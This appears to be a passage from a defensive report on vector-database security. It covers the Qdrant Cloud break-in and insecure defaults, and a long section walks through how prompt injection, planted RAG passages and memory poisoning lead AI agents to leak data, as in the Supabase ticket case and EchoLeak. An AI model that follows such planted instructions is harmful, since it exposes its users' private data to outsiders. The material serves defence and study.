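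Such credentials are valuable because automation needs broad rights. A program that creates, updates and restarts customers' databases must be able to log in to the systems that run them without a person approving each step. The stolen credentials gave the intruder administrative rights over part of the control plane, from which the intruder took further credentials for the systems that run customers' clusters.

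| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late November | The intruder entered Qdrant's cloud infrastructure |
| December 3 | Qdrant's security team detected suspicious activity |
| December 3, 15:10 to 15:55 UTC | A change to database credentials disrupted the web console, the cloud programming interface and some software downloads |
| December 5 | Qdrant's status page showed all services working normally |
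| December 6, from 16:45 UTC | Qdrant scheduled urgent replacement of the machines under customers' clusters in several Azure regions |

Antipov attributes the 45-minute disruption on December 3 to the intruder, who was still interfering with the systems after Qdrant detected the break-in. Qdrant restored the services by resetting the compromised credentials. It also revoked the stolen access, restricted network connections to the affected systems and expanded its logging.

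The work on December 6 was unusually disruptive. In *Security maintenance* (2026), Qdrant told customers in Southeast Asia that each cluster would be unavailable for about 30 minutes, even if it ran on several machines. Operators can normally keep such a cluster running by replacing its machines one at a time, so Qdrant seems to have prioritized speed. A collection of these notices by outages.live, *Qdrant Cloud outage, Dec 6 2026 (ongoing)* (2026), also lists Japan, the United Kingdom, Germany and the eastern United States, with up to an hour of downtime in the last two.

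The notices call this security maintenance but don't mention the break-in. The timing makes a connection very likely. Changing a password shuts out someone who relies on it, but an intruder who has had administrative access to a machine may have left a hidden program there, and replacing the machine removes that program.

All the listed regions are in Microsoft's Azure cloud, although Qdrant Cloud also runs on Amazon's and Google's. The intruder may have reached only the Azure systems, or Qdrant may have dealt with the others differently.

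### What Qdrant has confirmed

Qdrant has confirmed the break-in but not a theft of customers' documents. This was the position on December 6, with the investigation still under way:

| Question | Answer so far |
|---|---|
| Did the intruder have administrative access to part of the cloud infrastructure? | Yes |
| Did the intruder obtain credentials for systems that run customers' clusters? | Yes |
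| Did the intruder copy customers' names and email addresses? | Qdrant can't rule it out |
| Did the intruder copy data from customers' clusters? | Possible, but not established |
| How did someone steal the first credentials? | Qdrant has not said |
| Who was the intruder, and how many customers did the break-in affect? | Unknown |

The intruder had credentials that could read a directory of Qdrant Cloud users' names and email addresses. Qdrant didn't log such reads, so customers may never learn whether someone copied their details. It is safer for them to assume that someone did and to be wary of messages about the break-in. Qdrant warned them that criminals might pose as its staff, and said it would not ask for passwords, keys or payments in connection with the incident.

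The lack of evidence about the clusters is only mildly reassuring. The intruder had access for at least three days, even if "late November" means November 30. At 100 megabits a second, that is enough time to copy about 3.2 terabytes, or more than 450 collections the size of the earlier million-record example. This doesn't show that the intruder copied anything, and a cautious intruder might have avoided large transfers that could attract attention.

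Qdrant advised customers to replace their clusters' keys, check the available logs for unauthorized connections and look for unexpected changes to their data. The intruder may have copied the old keys. An empty log doesn't prove that a cluster is safe, because someone with administrative access to the underlying machine could copy the database's files directly, without sending a request that the database would log.

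Qdrant has also not yet explained whether the intruder could have used the control plane to reach databases in Hybrid Cloud, which customers run on their own infrastructure and Qdrant manages centrally. Hybrid Cloud customers had trouble downloading software during the disruption on December 3. Qdrant's notices on December 6 said that Hybrid Cloud was "not affected", but they were referring to the maintenance, not the break-in.

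### What a hosted service removes and what it concentrates

Hosting removes the most common mistake in the surveys, putting a database online without authentication. It also makes one company with specialists responsible for updates, instead of thousands of customers. Some flaws don't affect the hosted version, such as CVE-2026-25628, which let read-only callers write to files on a self-hosted Qdrant server. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-6654* reports that Qdrant Cloud was unaffected because its configuration folder is not writable.

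In exchange, the customer accepts risks that it can't control or even see. Before the break-in, a Qdrant Cloud customer could not have known that Qdrant didn't log reads of its user directory, or how much access Qdrant's automation credentials gave. Attackers also have reason to spend much more effort on a shared provider, because one stolen credential may be enough to reach many customers, while databases that companies run themselves have to be found and broken into one at a time.

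The same applies to other services that hold customers' keys. In November 2026, an attacker broke into Airbyte Cloud, which copies data between companies' systems, and accessed some of the credentials that customers had stored there. A customer who uses such a service to load a vector database has to give it a key, and could lose the database's contents without anyone attacking the database provider. Tricot (2026), in *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident*, writes that Airbyte has since replaced long-lived credentials with short-lived ones that have limited permissions. These are less useful to a thief because they give access to fewer systems, and for less time. There is no known connection between this attack and the one on Qdrant.

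A hosted database is probably still the safer choice for a small firm like Brenna Pumps, which has no one to install updates or check ports. Break-ins at providers are much rarer than open servers, and the firm can limit the damage from a leaked key by using separate projects and read-only roles. A company that has a capable security team and holds documents that could ruin it if they leaked may prefer to run the database itself, or to keep those few documents out of the hosted one.

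## Why a private network does not protect a database from a misled agent

A company that runs its own vector database often puts it on a private network and leaves authentication off. Strangers can't connect to the database directly, but if an AI agent on the network reads a web page, email or support ticket they wrote, they may be able to change the queries the agent sends to the database.

### The trusted-subnet assumption

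A subnet is a group of machines with neighboring network addresses. The trusted-subnet assumption is the belief that a database can accept requests from such a group without further checks. At its strongest, the argument has three premises:

1. Only machines that the company has approved can connect to the database.
2. Those machines run only software that the company has chosen.
3. That software makes only the kinds of request that its developers wrote.

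If all three are true, an outsider can't query the database, so a password would add little. For ordinary software this is a good argument. If Brenna Pumps's chatbot always turns a question into a vector and fetches the five nearest passages, nothing a customer types can make it download a snapshot. The network rule also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. Strangers couldn't have used the login bypasses in Chroma and Milvus on servers they couldn't reach.

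The assumption also fits the history of these products. *VectorSmuggle* (2026), a paper on hiding stolen data in embeddings, points out that vector databases developed around recommendations and public search, where the vectors weren't secret and nobody expected tampering. UpGuard compares vector databases to the search engine Elasticsearch, whose developers once left out authentication because they considered it the web application's job, but changed their minds after frequent leaks.

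Agents make the third premise false. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by querying databases or fetching web pages. Developers write the tools, but the model chooses which ones to use and what to send, based partly on text it has just read.

That text may contain a prompt injection, which a model can mistake for an instruction because the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved passages reach it as one sequence of text. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that developers can't reliably screen out injections by checking the text's format, as they can with more structured input, because natural language has no fixed format. *RAG security* (Schneider, 2026) adds that RAG systems treat users' questions as untrusted but retrieved passages as trusted, although both enter the same prompt.

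A request that results from an injection looks normal to the database because it comes from an approved address and carries the usual key, if there is one. Security researchers call such an agent a "confused deputy", meaning a program that has been led to use its authority for someone who lacks it.

Most security frameworks don't yet account for misled agents, according to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026). The paper compares 16 frameworks with a list of 193 threats and finds that most assume clear boundaries between trusted and untrusted systems. An attacker who controls a model's decisions can use its tools without exploiting any flaw in the tools' code. An AI model generated the threat list and an expert reviewed it, so it describes possible threats, not attacks that have been observed.

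### Reaching an open database through a network tool

Brenna's purchasing department might have an agent that compares suppliers. The agent runs on an office server and can send web requests to any address. The firm's Qdrant server is on the same subnet and requires no API key, because only office machines can reach it.

One supplier's web page contains instructions that human visitors can't see but the agent reads: look for databases on the office network and send whatever you find to the supplier's site. If the agent complies, its tool contacts the Qdrant server, which accepts the request and returns the Calder Dairy contract. The agent then sends the contract to the supplier. The supplier never connects to Brenna's network, and the firewall works as the firm intended.

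Five conditions have to hold for this to work:

| Condition | A control that removes it |
|---|---|
| The agent reads text that an outsider can influence | Allowing only sources that the firm controls |
| The model follows the instruction | None, though a more resistant model makes it less likely |
| The tool can reach the database | Blocking the tool from private addresses |
| The database requires no credentials | Turning on authentication |
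| The agent can send the result to the outsider | Allowing outgoing requests only to approved sites |

Restricting what this agent reads would defeat its purpose, since it needs to visit suppliers' sites. Blocking private addresses has almost no downside, because the agent has no reason to visit them. Authentication also has little downside, but it helps only if the agent can't find the key. If the agent can open files on a machine where the chatbot's settings contain the key, an attacker could inject an instruction to look there first.

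None of the documented cases below is an attack of exactly this kind on a vector database, but the mechanism is plausible. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, cites research in which a simple injection turned an agent's access to data into a way of stealing it.

### Using the agent's own credentials

Authentication doesn't stop an injection if the agent has a valid key. In 2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated this with Supabase, the PostgreSQL hosting service, using ordinary tables rather than vectors. Pomerium's account of the demonstration describes three parties: a customer who could only create their own support tickets and messages, a human support worker who could answer tickets but not open sensitive tables, and a developer's AI agent that could read everything.

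The customer filed a ticket that contained instructions for an AI model. Later the developer asked Cursor, an AI coding tool, to list the latest tickets. General Analysis, quoted by Willison, explains that Cursor connected with the service_role key, which is exempt from row-level security. Cursor could therefore do as the ticket instructed, which was to read a private table of access tokens for other services and add the tokens to the ticket as a new message. The customer only had to reopen the ticket to read them. If the human support worker had tried to follow the same instructions, the database would have blocked them.

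Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) responds that row-level security remained fully enforced and that no customer had reported such a leak, but acknowledges that the agent ran with higher privileges. PostgreSQL applied its rules correctly, but those rules allowed this role to read every row.

Here the attack depended on four conditions:

| Condition | A control that removes it |
|---|---|
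| The agent reads text from an outsider | Keeping tickets away from agents with broad access |
| Its credentials cover data that the outsider may not see | A role limited to the tables and rows that the task needs |
| The model follows the instruction | None that works every time |
| The result goes somewhere that the outsider can read | Read-only access, so that the agent can't add a message |

According to the documentation for Supabase's MCP server, which connects agents to the database, read-only mode runs queries as a PostgreSQL user that can't write. The restriction therefore holds whatever the model does. Willison agrees that this blocks the route by which data leaked in the demonstration, but still considers a read-only connection very risky. An agent that can also send email or open web pages has another way to pass on what it reads.

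Supabase had tried to solve the problem at the level of the model by wrapping query results in warnings not to follow any commands inside them and experimenting with AI classifiers that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, and the company now advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data. That advice suits a coding tool, which can work with test data, but not Brenna's chatbot, which has to read real contracts to answer questions about them.

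Another common precaution is to make a person approve each action. Supabase recommends this but warns that people tire of checking. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty add that an approval screen may show a phrase such as "Update customer record" instead of the database command, so even an attentive person can't see what they are approving.

### EchoLeak and the limits of narrow credentials

Limiting an agent to what its user may read would not have stopped EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions from an employee's emails and files, and it could already read only what that employee could. The security company Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. As Reddy and Gujral describe it, an attack would have gone like this:

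1. An outsider sent an employee an email with hidden instructions.
2. Later, the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question about work.
3. Copilot's search retrieved the outsider's email along with internal documents.
4. Following the instructions, Copilot put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer.
5. The employee's software tried to load the image, which sent the details to the outsider.

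The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email. The attacker had no account, no access to Copilot and no connection to the company's network. Three safeguards failed in turn: a filter for injected instructions, a filter for links in answers, and a browser rule that limited which sites could supply images. The browser rule allowed the request because it went through an approved Microsoft service, which then contacted the attacker's server. A list of permitted sites can therefore be bypassed if any service on it forwards requests to sites that aren't.

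Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published it on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection stealing data from a production AI system, but the only known use was the researchers' own test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* attributes the flaw to design weaknesses typical of RAG assistants, though neither account names a vector database.

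Similar attacks have continued. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports one from August 2026 in which Copilot disclosed a password. In another, Grok sent users' chats to an attacker after summarizing a web page that contained encrypted instructions. The encrypted text was meaningless to filters that scanned the page. A researcher had reported the Grok flaw in June, but it could still be exploited when the news appeared.

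An attacker can sometimes get private data by asking an agent that has access to it. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents in healthcare, cites an experiment in which agents handed over 124 email records to someone who wasn't their owner but who worded the request suitably. It warns that an agent with access to a clinical database could disclose patients' records in the same way. In an authorized test described by El Yadini (2026), in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, a company's support assistant refused direct questions about itself but answered when the tester asked for data instead of prose. It disclosed retrieved documents with their metadata, and the tester could list the contents of its knowledge base. In effect, the tester could export documents through an assistant on an approved machine. El Yadini concludes that the company has to filter the assistant's output, because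 its existing rules applied only to the question.

### Planting passages in the database

Someone who can write to a vector database can influence an agent without contacting it, by adding a passage that contains an instruction. The agent retrieves the passage when a user asks about its subject. UpGuard demonstrated the planting and retrieval of such passages, using false documents on an open Chroma server to send a chatbot's users to an attacker's site. Those documents didn't need to contain instructions for the model because the users were the target.

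Snyk's *RAGPoison* (2025) showed with Qdrant that records planted in a database can change a chatbot's answers. The researchers loaded *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* into a chatbot as 179 passages, then wrote planted records directly to the database, which had no authentication. When someone asked for the name of the cat, the chatbot didn't answer and instead returned a single word that the planted text had specified. The word was harmless, but planted text could give a more damaging instruction to an agent with tools.

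The demonstration used 274,944 planted records, or 1,536 for every real passage, so anyone who looked at the size of the collection would have noticed. An attacker targeting a particular question may need very few. Schneider cites research presented at the 2025 USENIX Security conference, in which five documents written for one question controlled the answer more than 90% of the time, even among millions of others.

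| Condition | A control that removes it |
|---|---|
| An untrusted person can add or change records | Requiring credentials to write, and checking documents before indexing them |
| A search returns the planted passage | Searching only sources that someone has reviewed |
| The model follows the passage, or the user believes it | None that works every time |
| The agent can do harm with its tools | Giving the agent no tools except search |

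Snyk also recommends having the application compute all vectors itself, the same precaution that helps against the Black-Hole Attack. This precaution doesn't stop someone from writing a passage that is genuinely about the chosen subject.

Writing to the database doesn't always require access to it. If Brenna indexes its support tickets, any customer can add a passage by contacting support. Some agents also save notes in a vector database as long-term memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text on a web page becomes a stored "fact" that the agent relies on weeks later, in unrelated work. The agent writes the "fact" to the database itself, from an approved machine and with valid credentials. Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* used a purpose-built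 database agent to examine both planted passages and instructions stored in ordinary tables.

The attacker may need access only once. If Brenna's server was open for a week in March, adding a password in April keeps the intruder out but leaves any planted passages in place. A backup made in between would contain them too. To be sure of removing the planted passages, the firm would have to compare the collection with the original documents or rebuild it from those documents.

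### McKinsey's Lilli: an older route to the same place

In the best-documented incident of 2026 involving stored documents for an AI application, an agent was the attacker, and no agent was misled. On February 28, 2026, an agent from CodeWall tested McKinsey's Lilli platform without human direction. It found public documentation for more than 200 of the platform's functions, 22 of which required no login.

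One of these functions saved users' searches to a database. It handled the search terms safely but copied the names of the data fields straight into a database command. The agent could use a technique known as SQL injection, adding its own commands by sending specially written field names. CodeWall says the agent had full read and write access to the production database within two hours. The agent reached the document passages and records of more than 266,000 vector stores at OpenAI. CodeWall didn't name the product that held the passages.

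Rajat Rai, a security director quoted in The Stack, called this a set of classic application-security failures that happened to reach an AI system. He is right about the cause, but the database was in the same position as one queried by a misled agent, because it executed commands that an outsider sent through a trusted application. A network rule that admitted only Lilli's own servers would not have blocked those commands.

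The database also held the system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. CodeWall found 95 sets of them and reports that it could have changed them, which would have affected answers to more than 43,000 employees. This is more serious than a planted passage because a model is supposed to follow its system prompt, so better resistance to injection would not have helped. CodeWall's claim that such a change leaves no log trail is too strong, since a database can log changes to its records if the operator turns on logging.

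CodeWall reported the problem on March 1, and McKinsey closed the unprotected functions the next day. An outside forensic firm carried out McKinsey's investigation, according to The Decoder.

Only some of these cases involved a vector database:

| Case | Did it involve a vector database? | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Supabase support ticket, 2025 | No, ordinary PostgreSQL tables | Read private tables through a developer's agent |
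| EchoLeak, 2025 | Not identified, though Copilot did retrieve documents | Receive an employee's data after sending one email |
| UpGuard's demonstration, 2025 | Yes, Chroma | Replace documents that a chatbot relied on |
| Snyk's demonstration, 2025 | Yes, Qdrant | Control a chatbot's answers with planted passages |
| McKinsey's Lilli, 2026 | Probably, but the product is unknown | Read stored passages and rewrite system prompts |
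| Support assistant, 2026 | Not identified | List the documents behind the assistant |

Researchers carried out all six attacks in the table, and the accounts include no criminal use of them. The cases are good evidence that the mechanisms work, but not of how often attackers use them. In none of the six did an outsider copy a company's private vector database by misleading an agent on the same network, although each part of such an attack has worked separately.

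### What a private network still prevents

The damage described in earlier sections mostly came from servers on the public internet, which is a fair argument for private networks. UpGuard's survey found 406 leaking Chroma servers, and a firewall would have hidden all of them from it.

Injection is also harder to carry out at scale than scanning. An attacker can scan millions of addresses without knowing anything about their owners. To steal Brenna's contracts through the purchasing agent, the attacker would need the agent to visit the right page and have a suitable tool, and would have to guess how to find and query the database. Many attempts would fail because of simple errors, such as a wrong port number.

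Brenna should therefore keep its private network and add a database password, even though the network seems to make one unnecessary. The password takes a few minutes to set up and also protects the contracts from an infected laptop or a curious colleague.

### Whether better models solve the problem

Newer models do resist injection much better, and some tests now record no successes at all. Many of the published figures come from system cards, the test reports that AI companies release with their models. VentureBeat summarized the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and The Decoder the card for Opus 5, from July:

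| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical desktop, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical desktop, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical desktop, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | The same general test | 15 | 2.0% |
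| Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |

In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an outside injection test. If that was the Gray Swan test and the test hadn't changed, the rate for Mythos 5.1 must be below 2.0%.

The setting matters as much as the model. Opus 4.6 never failed in one environment and failed most of the time in another, so Brenna can't use a failure rate measured on coding to predict how its purchasing agent will behave. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar difference for GPT-5.6, which rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, as it would for an agent that searches databases.

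Even if none of 129 randomly chosen attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 3/129, or about 2.3%, by a common rule of thumb. A low rate against human testers may also be a poor guide to how a model would do against a stronger attacker. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios against the older model GPT-5.1, while human testers did so in 13%.

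Even a low rate can add up, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a success rate of 1%, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
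| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's attack success rates for that older model as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after 100. It rose more slowly, probably because every variation of the attack failed on some tasks, while early attempts succeeded on others. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that small percentages can add up than for forecasting the actual rate. Applied to Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 attempts, it gives about 13% after 100, which may well be too high for the same reason.

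Repeated attempts also risk detection. Someone at Brenna would probably notice a hundred support tickets with strange instructions. But the attacker could instead send one ticket to each of a hundred companies, and no single company would see a pattern.

A model that never follows instructions in retrieved passages may still repeat false information from them, such as a wrong telephone number, as long as it looks like an ordinary fact. Companies also do not always use the newest model. Snyk's attack failed against Gemini 2.5, so the researchers demonstrated it on the older Gemini 2.0. A company that chose an older model to save money would have been less protected. Requiring a key to write to the database would have blocked Snyk's planted records with either model, however many times the attacker tried.

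## What the cases share, where they differ and which controls help

Four of the six products answer requests from strangers until an operator changes something. pgvector and Pinecone require a login or a key from the start, and their documented failures happened elsewhere:

| Product | Access to a new installation | Who can copy a collection | Narrowest limit on a caller | Main documented failure |
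|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma | Open, and the standard server has no login | Anyone who can reach it, unless a proxy blocks them | None on the standard server | Servers left open, including My Jedai's |
| Weaviate | Open | Anyone who can read the collection | One tenant in a collection | Servers left open |
| Qdrant | Open | Anyone with a read-only key | One collection | Servers left open, and the break-in at Qdrant Cloud |
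| Milvus | Open | Anyone, until the operator turns on authentication | One collection | Functions on port 9091 that needed no password |
| pgvector | Login required, local connections only | Anyone who can read the table, up to the rows that a policy allows | One row or column | Missing row policies on hosted PostgreSQL |
| Pinecone | Key required | Anyone with a key that can read records | One project | Keys leaked by other applications |

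Safe defaults and fine-grained permissions don't always go together. Weaviate can limit a caller to one tenant, but it allows unauthenticated access by default. Pinecone requires authentication by default but can't limit a key to one index. In Weaviate, Qdrant and Pinecone, any key that can search a collection can also copy it. With pgvector, an operator can prevent this by limiting callers to a search function.

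### Four causes

The cases have four main causes, and a database password would have prevented only some of them:

| Cause | Documented cases | Would a database password have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator left a setting open | The 406 leaking Chroma servers, and Supabase tables without row-level security | Yes for Chroma, but not for Supabase, where every visitor gets a public key |
| The software's own check was defective | Chroma's tenant flaws, and Milvus's port 9091 | No |
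| Someone stole a key | Pinecone keys on Flowise servers, and credentials at Qdrant Cloud | No |
| An outsider misled a trusted caller | The Supabase support ticket, and EchoLeak | No |

Real cases often combine these causes. The Pinecone keys leaked because of a defective login check in Flowise, a separate program. Snyk could mislead a chatbot because the chatbot's Qdrant database accepted writes without a key. At McKinsey, a flaw in the application let an outsider's commands reach the database from a trusted machine.

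The evidence is strongest for open settings, which exposed real people's data in every survey that looked for it. There is no confirmed attack using the defects in Chroma and Milvus, and every case of a misled agent here comes from researchers' tests. But internet scans can find open servers, not stolen keys or misled agents, so the surveys are a poor guide to how common the other causes are.

### What new defaults did for MongoDB

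Orca Security expects vector databases to follow the same path as MongoDB, Elasticsearch and Redis, which improved their defaults and documentation only after large leaks. MongoDB's history is the easiest to check against numbers.

In January 2017, MongoDB servers with default settings let anyone who could reach them browse, download, overwrite or delete their data, according to Krebs on Security (2017). Attackers were erasing databases and demanding payment for their return. Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) reported that about 56,000 MongoDB servers were on the internet that month and that half of them were already being held to ransom.

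*SoK: An Analysis of Protocol Design* (2016) records more than 40,000 unprotected MongoDB databases in February 2015, after which MongoDB made major changes to its documentation. Six months later, a scan by the security firm BinaryEdge still found more than 39,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *Configuration problems leaking Big Data all over the Web* (2015). The founder of Shodan counted at least 35,000 that December, and eWeek (2017) reported no decline by January 2017. Better documentation evidently wasn't enough to solve the problem, which is a bad sign for products that rely on a warning in theirs.

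MongoDB then changed the software. According to MongoDB's *Bind to localhost by default* (2017), a new server would accept connections only from its own machine unless the operator chose otherwise, starting with production version 3.6. These are the counts before and after:

| Date | MongoDB servers | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Over 40,000 | Unprotected databases |
| August 2015 | Over 39,000 | Exposed databases |
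| December 2015 | At least 35,000 | Servers without authentication |
| January 2017 | About 28,000 of 56,000 | Servers held to ransom |
| Published in 2026 | About 3,100 of 208,500 | Reachable servers without protection |

The last row is the Flare count that ThaiCERT cited. The unprotected share of reachable servers fell from at least 50% to 1.5%, even though the number of reachable servers almost quadrupled. The counts come from different companies using different methods, but method alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

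It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the new default, because the ransom attacks also destroyed many unprotected databases and frightened the owners of others. The change didn't turn on authentication, which operators still have to enable themselves, according to MongoDB's *Network and Configuration Hardening for Self-Managed Deployments*. The new default probably helped by keeping trial installations limited to local connections. Operators who want remote connections have to enable them and see a security warning in the process.

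The default also had limits. According to MongoDB's older documentation, its official packages for the main Linux families already accepted only local connections by default from version 2.6 on, but copies installed in other ways did not. Tens of thousands of servers were still exposed in those years. A new default does nothing for people who never update. Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid* found that 40% of the exposed servers in one count ran version 1.8.1, which was already very old. Most owners of exposed Chroma servers haven't updated either, so a safer Chroma release would protect new users first and might never reach the others.

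Operators can undo a safe default without knowing it. eSecurity Planet's *MongoDB Ransomware Is Still Actively Hitting Exposed Databases* attributes many of the remaining cases to default or copied configurations that open MongoDB to the whole network. Flare's *MongoDB Ransom Isn’t Back* describes automated programs that still search for such servers.

### Elasticsearch and the wider comparison

After the frequent leaks that UpGuard mentions, Elasticsearch went further and turned authentication on by default in version 8.0, released in 2022.

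The effect of that change is hard to measure, partly because the starting point is uncertain. Rapid7 counted about 18,000 Elasticsearch servers on the internet in January 2017, while Infosec Institute reported roughly 35,000 at about the same time. In 2020, Shodan's *Elastic Data Exposure Grows to 3.2 PB* reported significant growth in insecure servers. Leaks have continued since the default changed. *European cloud giant Nextcloud exposes staff and clients in major data breach* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a misconfigured database that leaked 367,000 records, though a single case can't show whether leaks have become less common.

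Comparing products gives some support for secure defaults. *NoSQL security* (2022) tested several kinds of open data sources and found that MySQL, CouchDB and Cassandra, which require authentication, did better in most cases than products that don't. But PostgreSQL, which also normally requires a login, ranked second to MongoDB for compromised databases. Requiring a login by default doesn't protect a database if its operator chooses a weak password or turns the login off.

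### Where the comparison with older databases fails

Orca Security argues that leaks from vector databases are worse than leaks from older databases, because older databases hold structured records while vector databases hold whole documents and conversations with passwords in them. That contrast holds for a table of orders, but less so for Elasticsearch, which people have long used to search free text, or for MongoDB, which can store almost anything.

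A vector database often holds copies of data from systems that had separate permissions. At Brenna Pumps, the contracts may come from a folder that only sales managers can open, the complaints from the personnel system and the seal reports from engineering. Once a program has copied all three into one collection, a single mistake exposes them together. Because the database searches by meaning, a thief can look for passwords or layoffs without knowing what the firm calls its files or fields.

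The damage may also be harder to notice. MongoDB owners learned of the attacks when a ransom note replaced their data. A vector database usually holds copies, so Brenna could rebuild a deleted collection from the original documents and would have little reason to pay. That makes ransom less profitable, but without ransom notes, owners lose the warning that made many MongoDB owners act. The chatbot keeps working as before if someone reads the contracts or adds a false passage.

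Agents are the largest difference. MongoDB's change to its defaults dealt with strangers connecting directly, and the same change would help Chroma, Weaviate, Qdrant and Milvus just as much. It would do nothing about an agent that connects from an approved machine and has read an attacker's text. MongoDB's history is therefore a good reason to change the defaults, but not to expect the change to solve most of the problem.

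### Who is responsible

Some developers place security outside the database. Elasticsearch's developers once did, and Chroma's standard server still depends on a proxy for login. *Vector Databases Are Now Central to AI Apps* similarly treats the separation of tenants as a matter of secure application design. A good argument for this is that only the application can identify which employee asked a question.

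This argument doesn't justify anonymous access, though, because a database doesn't need any information about Brenna's staff to reject a request that has no credentials.

Suppliers often hold their customers responsible instead. When attackers were erasing MongoDB databases in 2017, the company's director of product security, Andreas Nilsson, said the attacks were preventable and told customers "you need to use these features correctly", as ITPro's *26,000 unsecured MongoDB servers hit by ransomware* reported. Lovable made a similar argument when it disputed the CVE for its customers' open tables. Customers do have to make some decisions about access, because only they know whether a table of hotel descriptions is meant to be public. But they can't repair a defective access check, and many won't know that a check is missing.

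Researchers mostly blame the defaults. *NoSQL Breakdown*, an academic study that scanned large ranges of internet addresses, attributes the exposures to products that grant access without authentication unless configured otherwise. Orca Security adds that many people who build AI applications know machine learning better than server security. Orca advises operators to enable authentication, but Chroma's standard server has none to enable, even though Orca says every major vector database, including Chroma, supports it.

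MongoDB's own conduct is the best evidence in this dispute. In the same year that it told customers to use the security features correctly, it decided to block remote connections by default rather than rely on customers to secure them. It explained to developers that many applications run on the same machine as their database, so the database may not need to face the internet even when the application does. Operators who needed remote connections could add one option. This was little extra work for them, and the change protected the operators least likely to read the manual.

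The makers of vector databases could do the same, but a local-only setting is awkward for software that people run in containers, where other programs have to connect over a network. PostgreSQL's Docker image, which forces users to choose whether to set a password, is a better model for that case. If Chroma or Qdrant did this, a newcomer would have to add one line of configuration. The company that builds the application would still be responsible for deciding which employees may read which documents.

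### What the published guidance covers

OWASP's 2025 entry on vector and embedding weaknesses recommends four controls: permission-aware databases with strict separation between groups, checks on documents and their sources, labels that control access to combined data, and retrieval logs that nobody can alter. It doesn't mention exposed ports or bulk export, so an operator could follow all four recommendations and still let users download a snapshot with any key.

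The OWASP entry is more useful on what goes into the database. In one of its examples, a job applicant puts white text on a white background in a résumé, telling the model to recommend the candidate. A human reader doesn't see the instruction, but the text extraction program passes it on. OWASP recommends extraction tools that ignore formatting and detect hidden content. These are worth using, but they won't catch an instruction written in visible text.

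OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list on August 3. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry on vectors dropped from eighth to ninth place, but its scope did not change. SC Media's summary includes the risk that one customer may infer the contents of another's documents even when authentication is on. This risk fits the timing and membership tests described earlier.

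The lower rank is weak evidence that the danger has fallen. A vote by practitioners counts for three quarters of the ranking, and data on 7,714 incidents counts for the rest. Those incidents came from public vulnerability databases, which record defects in products. When a company leaves its own Chroma server open, the mistake doesn't normally get a CVE number, so the most common failure in the surveys would hardly appear in the incident data. The same problem may affect prompt injection, which would have dropped out of the top ten on incident data alone. OWASP attributes this to defenders' efforts against prompt injection, which may be right, but incomplete records could produce the same result.

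In March, OWASP (2026) also published a longer guide to data security for generative AI. OWASP's project page lists the guide's 21 risks, including the security of vector store platforms. The guide groups the remedies for each risk into basic, stronger and advanced measures, which suits a small firm better than a single long list.

FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, publishes voluntary guidance for banks and their suppliers. Its *Vector-store access-control, encryption, and audit gaps* warns that missing roles, encryption or logs can let someone copy or change embeddings unnoticed. *Information Leaked to Vector Store* also covers caches and records of users' prompts, which can hold the same information as the database.

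### Seven controls for one chatbot

Suppose Brenna Pumps runs its own Qdrant server with 40,000 passages from contracts, manuals and support tickets. Its sales chatbot searches them and can also send email. The server has no key, and the chatbot returns every metadata field. The firm adds seven controls:

| Control | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials on every port | A stranger or a colleague connecting directly | Anyone with a key, and defects in the check |
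| Separate access for search and export | A chatbot user downloading the collection | Slow copying through many questions |
| A permission check for the person asking | A trainee reading Calder Dairy's contract | Someone misleading a manager's chatbot |
| A fixed list of metadata fields | File paths and customer numbers reaching the browser | Names and prices in the passages |
| Removal of secrets before indexing | A thief logging in to customers' systems | Secrets that the filter missed |
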